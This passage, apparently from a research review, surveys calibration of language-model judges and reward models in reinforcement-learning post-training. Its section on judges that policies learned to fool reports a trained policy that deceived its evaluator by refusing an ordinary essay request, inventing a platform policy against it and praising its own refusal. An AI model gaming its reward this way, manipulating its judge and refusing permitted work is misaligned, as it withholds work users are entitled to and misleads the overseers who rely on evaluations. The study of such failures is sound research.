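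A change in the share of correct solutions could explain much of the overconfidence. The Platt fit used a set in which 36% of solutions were correct. By Bayes' rule, a score of 0.5 from that fit should correspond to a probability of about 0.27 when only 17% are correct. The same reasoning may explain why the judge was too cautious on the full training set, where the starting model solved 69% of the problems in at least half of its attempts. The researchers propose refitting the judge with about 100 labelled hard solutions, but they have not trained a policy with a judge refitted this way.

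They did test how well the mathematics fit carried over to other subjects, using fixed sets of answers. The table shows expected calibration error before and after applying that fit:

| Subject | Decision model, before | After | Softmax judge, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.115 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.199 | 0.300 |
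| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| Code (MBPP+) | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.211 | 0.233 |

The fit improved the decision model's calibration in every new subject but worsened the softmax judge's in all of them, so a correction that transfers well for one judge may make another's calibration worse. Even the decision model's high scores for code were still too high. Code it scored above 0.9 was correct only 74% of the time, probably because the model can't run the code to find errors. Refitting with 100 labelled code answers lowered the error from 0.142 to 0.090.

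Good calibration also doesn't guarantee good ranking. The researchers tested an ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, whose raw scores gave an average probability of 0.90 for answers that were right 47% of the time. It still picked the better answer on RM-Bench 95.1% of the time, against 89.1% for the decision model. Skywork's developers had trained it on 26 million preference pairs that resemble that benchmark. The decision model was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.809 against Skywork's 0.708.

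### Accurate judges that policies learned to fool

A judge can match its reference scores closely and still be a bad source of rewards. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for human preferences. The large model scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of its scores. They then trained policies with GRPO, using each small judge's expected score as the reward, and had the large model evaluate the results.

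Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges learned to copy the large model's reasoning before reinforcement learning, but some had only reinforcement learning. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the large model on answers outside the training data, measured by Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100. Alpha penalises differences in scale as well as in ranking.

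| Judge | Agreement | Policy's score from the large model |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell late in training |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Fell late in training |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Did not stay high |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the large model | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the large model | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

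The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while the one with the lowest did not appear to. Nearly all the policies eventually received close to the maximum score from the judge used to train them. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the hacking but didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

The high scores in the last two rows were misleading as well. Liu and colleagues read the answers of a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had learned to deceive the large model. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, invented a platform policy that banned such essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. All 100 examples they inspected used this strategy. It still worked after they changed the large model's prompt, including by adding rules aimed at it.

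The same policy also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark, and scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The researchers also trained a policy with a pairwise judge, rewarding each answer by its share of wins against the others in its group. Training was about six times slower than with pointwise scores, and the resulting policy scored 90.8% on creative writing, again by manipulating the judge.

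These judges had far more reference scores than most calibration methods use, and they matched those scores closely on ordinary answers. The policies succeeded by writing answers unlike those in the judges' training data. A correction fitted to ordinary answers would have the same weakness.

Training length also matters. The deceptive policies' scores rose slowly at first, then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps. The decision-model experiment lasted only 100 steps, so its lack of reward hacking is encouraging but weak evidence about longer training. Its answer key does at least provide a measure of quality that the policy can't inflate with persuasive writing.

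Combining a judge with a program that checks part of the task can limit the damage. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) gave answers a bonus only if they earned a positive reward from the program and scored above the judge's average. Using the judge's average as the threshold is a simple form of self-calibration because it adjusts for a lenient or harsh judge without labels.

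The bonus generally raised scores for response quality, which is expected because the test used the same judging prompt as the reward. But a competing method that needs no judge scores did better on 10 of 11 measures with one policy and 7 of 11 with another. The experiment didn't vary the threshold's calibration, so it shows only that this form of judge reward was not the best option.

### Models that reward themselves

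Some methods use a single model as both judge and policy. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write several answers to each prompt and score them, then trained it with DPO on pairs chosen by those scores. After three rounds, the model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. It also became better at judging answers. However, the leaderboard relies on another language-model judge, and its raw win rates are sensitive to answer length.

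The scoring prompt awards an answer up to five points. The first is for relevance, the second for covering a substantial part of the question, and the third for answering its basic elements usefully. The fourth is for a clear, well-organised answer written from an AI assistant's perspective, and the fifth is for an expert answer tailored to the question.

DPO uses only the order of these scores, so ties and errors in scoring particular answers matter more than the scale. For example, a policy could earn the fourth point by sounding like an assistant. Ties could become more common as the policy improves. If 80% of its answers earn five points, four answers to the same prompt will all score five 41% of the time, leaving no pair to train on.

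Several later methods keep the five-point prompt but change how they use the scores:

- *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also has the model evaluate its own judgments, so that training can improve its judging directly.
- *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) trains the model so that its different internal ways of rewarding an answer agree.
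- *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) uses past and future versions of the model to choose the better and worse answers in each pair.

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that the earlier methods work poorly for mathematics, and has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead. None of these changes calibrates the scores. Greater consistency can remove noise, but a model can still be consistently wrong about its own answers.

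*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers a theoretical account, but its reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its own answer, rather than a written score from 1 to 5. An answer twenty times as likely as another gets a reward about 3 points higher, and training depends on the size of that difference as well as its sign. The theory therefore doesn't establish that written scores are reliable.

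### Calibrating the policy's stated confidence

Calibration can also apply to the confidence a policy states in its own answers. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that policies trained with human feedback stated higher confidence than their starting models, and traced part of the problem to reward models. They added a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of an answer and a low score (0 to 3) to another. The reward models usually gave a higher reward to the high-confidence copy, even when the answer was bad.

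The researchers proposed two remedies. PPO-M fine-tunes the reward model before training the policy. It uses existing preference pairs, with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, and adds high confidence $h$ or low confidence $l$ to each. The loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(y_c,h) - R(y_c,l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(R(y_r,l) - R(y_r,h)\big)$$

This teaches the reward model to favour high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. It needs no new labels, but the loss rewards confidence in the chosen answer even when both answers are wrong.

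PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, gets the reward $\hat r$ for what remains and compares it with a running average of past rewards, $\bar r$:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1.0:

| Reward without confidence | Final reward at confidence 0.9 | Final reward at confidence 0.1 |
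|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

PPO-C rewards the policy for expressing high confidence when its answer scores above the running average and low confidence when it scores below. But that average covers many prompts, and an ordinary reward model's scores may not be comparable across them. If the reward model gives low scores to all poems, PPO-C will train the policy to express low confidence even in its good poems. Putting the scores on a common scale could help.

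Leng and colleagues tested both methods with Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They also trained a control policy with PPO that had the same confidence prompts as PPO-M but the original reward model. These are the results for Llama-3-8B when it answered without reasoning first:

| Training | CommonsenseQA: calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy | SciQ: calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
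| Ordinary PPO | 0.173 | 0.582 | 76.4% | 0.068 | 0.651 | 91.1% |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 0.222 | 0.511 | 77.5% | 0.096 | 0.505 | 90.4% |
| PPO-M | 0.121 | 0.557 | 77.1% | 0.027 | 0.612 | 89.8% |
| PPO-C | 0.046 | 0.584 | 77.0% | 0.032 | 0.589 | 90.6% |

PPO-M and the control differ only in their reward model, so comparing them isolates its effect. Correcting the reward model nearly halved the calibration error on CommonsenseQA and cut it by more than two-thirds on SciQ. It also made the policy's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But PPO-M was worse at this separation, as measured by AUROC, than ordinary PPO on both tests, so much of its better calibration came from stating lower confidence overall.

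Removing the bias from the reward model changed the behaviour tied to that bias but did not clearly improve general answer quality. On MT-Bench, which is scored out of 10, Llama-3-8B got 8.05 with PPO-M, 7.81 with the control and 8.00 with ordinary PPO. On Arena-Hard, it got 14.1, 13.4 and 14.6, in the same order. Mistral-7B did slightly better with PPO-M than with the control on MT-Bench (7.95 against 7.83) but worse on Arena-Hard (9.9 against 11.7).

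### Judges in current large-scale training

Large developers now use language-model judges in training, but they publish little about calibration. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-playing, for example, include creativity, coherence and consistency over long dialogues. Developers often document these practices only in part, according to the survey.

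Agnihotri and Kapoor describe how three of the main open-weight models use judges:

| Model | Judge used in training |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | The policy itself evaluates answers with a rubric, replacing a reward model that outputs a single number |
| Kimi K2 | The model compares pairs of answers using a rubric |
| Kimi K3 | An AI agent writes a rubric and ranks answers in a tournament of pairwise comparisons |

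According to the review, none of the three developers reports whether its judge's scores are calibrated. The Kimi K2 report lists better handling of calibrated uncertainty as future work.

The two Kimi models rely on comparisons, so position bias and errors about particular answers matter more than the numeric scale. For DeepSeek-V4, the importance of calibration depends on how training uses the judge's output. In the developer's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the finished model won 66% of comparisons with Gemini 3.1 Pro on one set of Chinese report-writing tasks. This result reflects the whole training process, so it can't show what the judge contributed.

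Gnani.AI is an exception in that it addressed calibration, rewarding its judge for accurate scores as well as correct rankings. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports that the judge's calibration kept improving during training while its ranking accuracy did not. A developer who tracked only ranking accuracy would have missed that improvement, but it would take a separate training run to find out whether it leads to a better policy.
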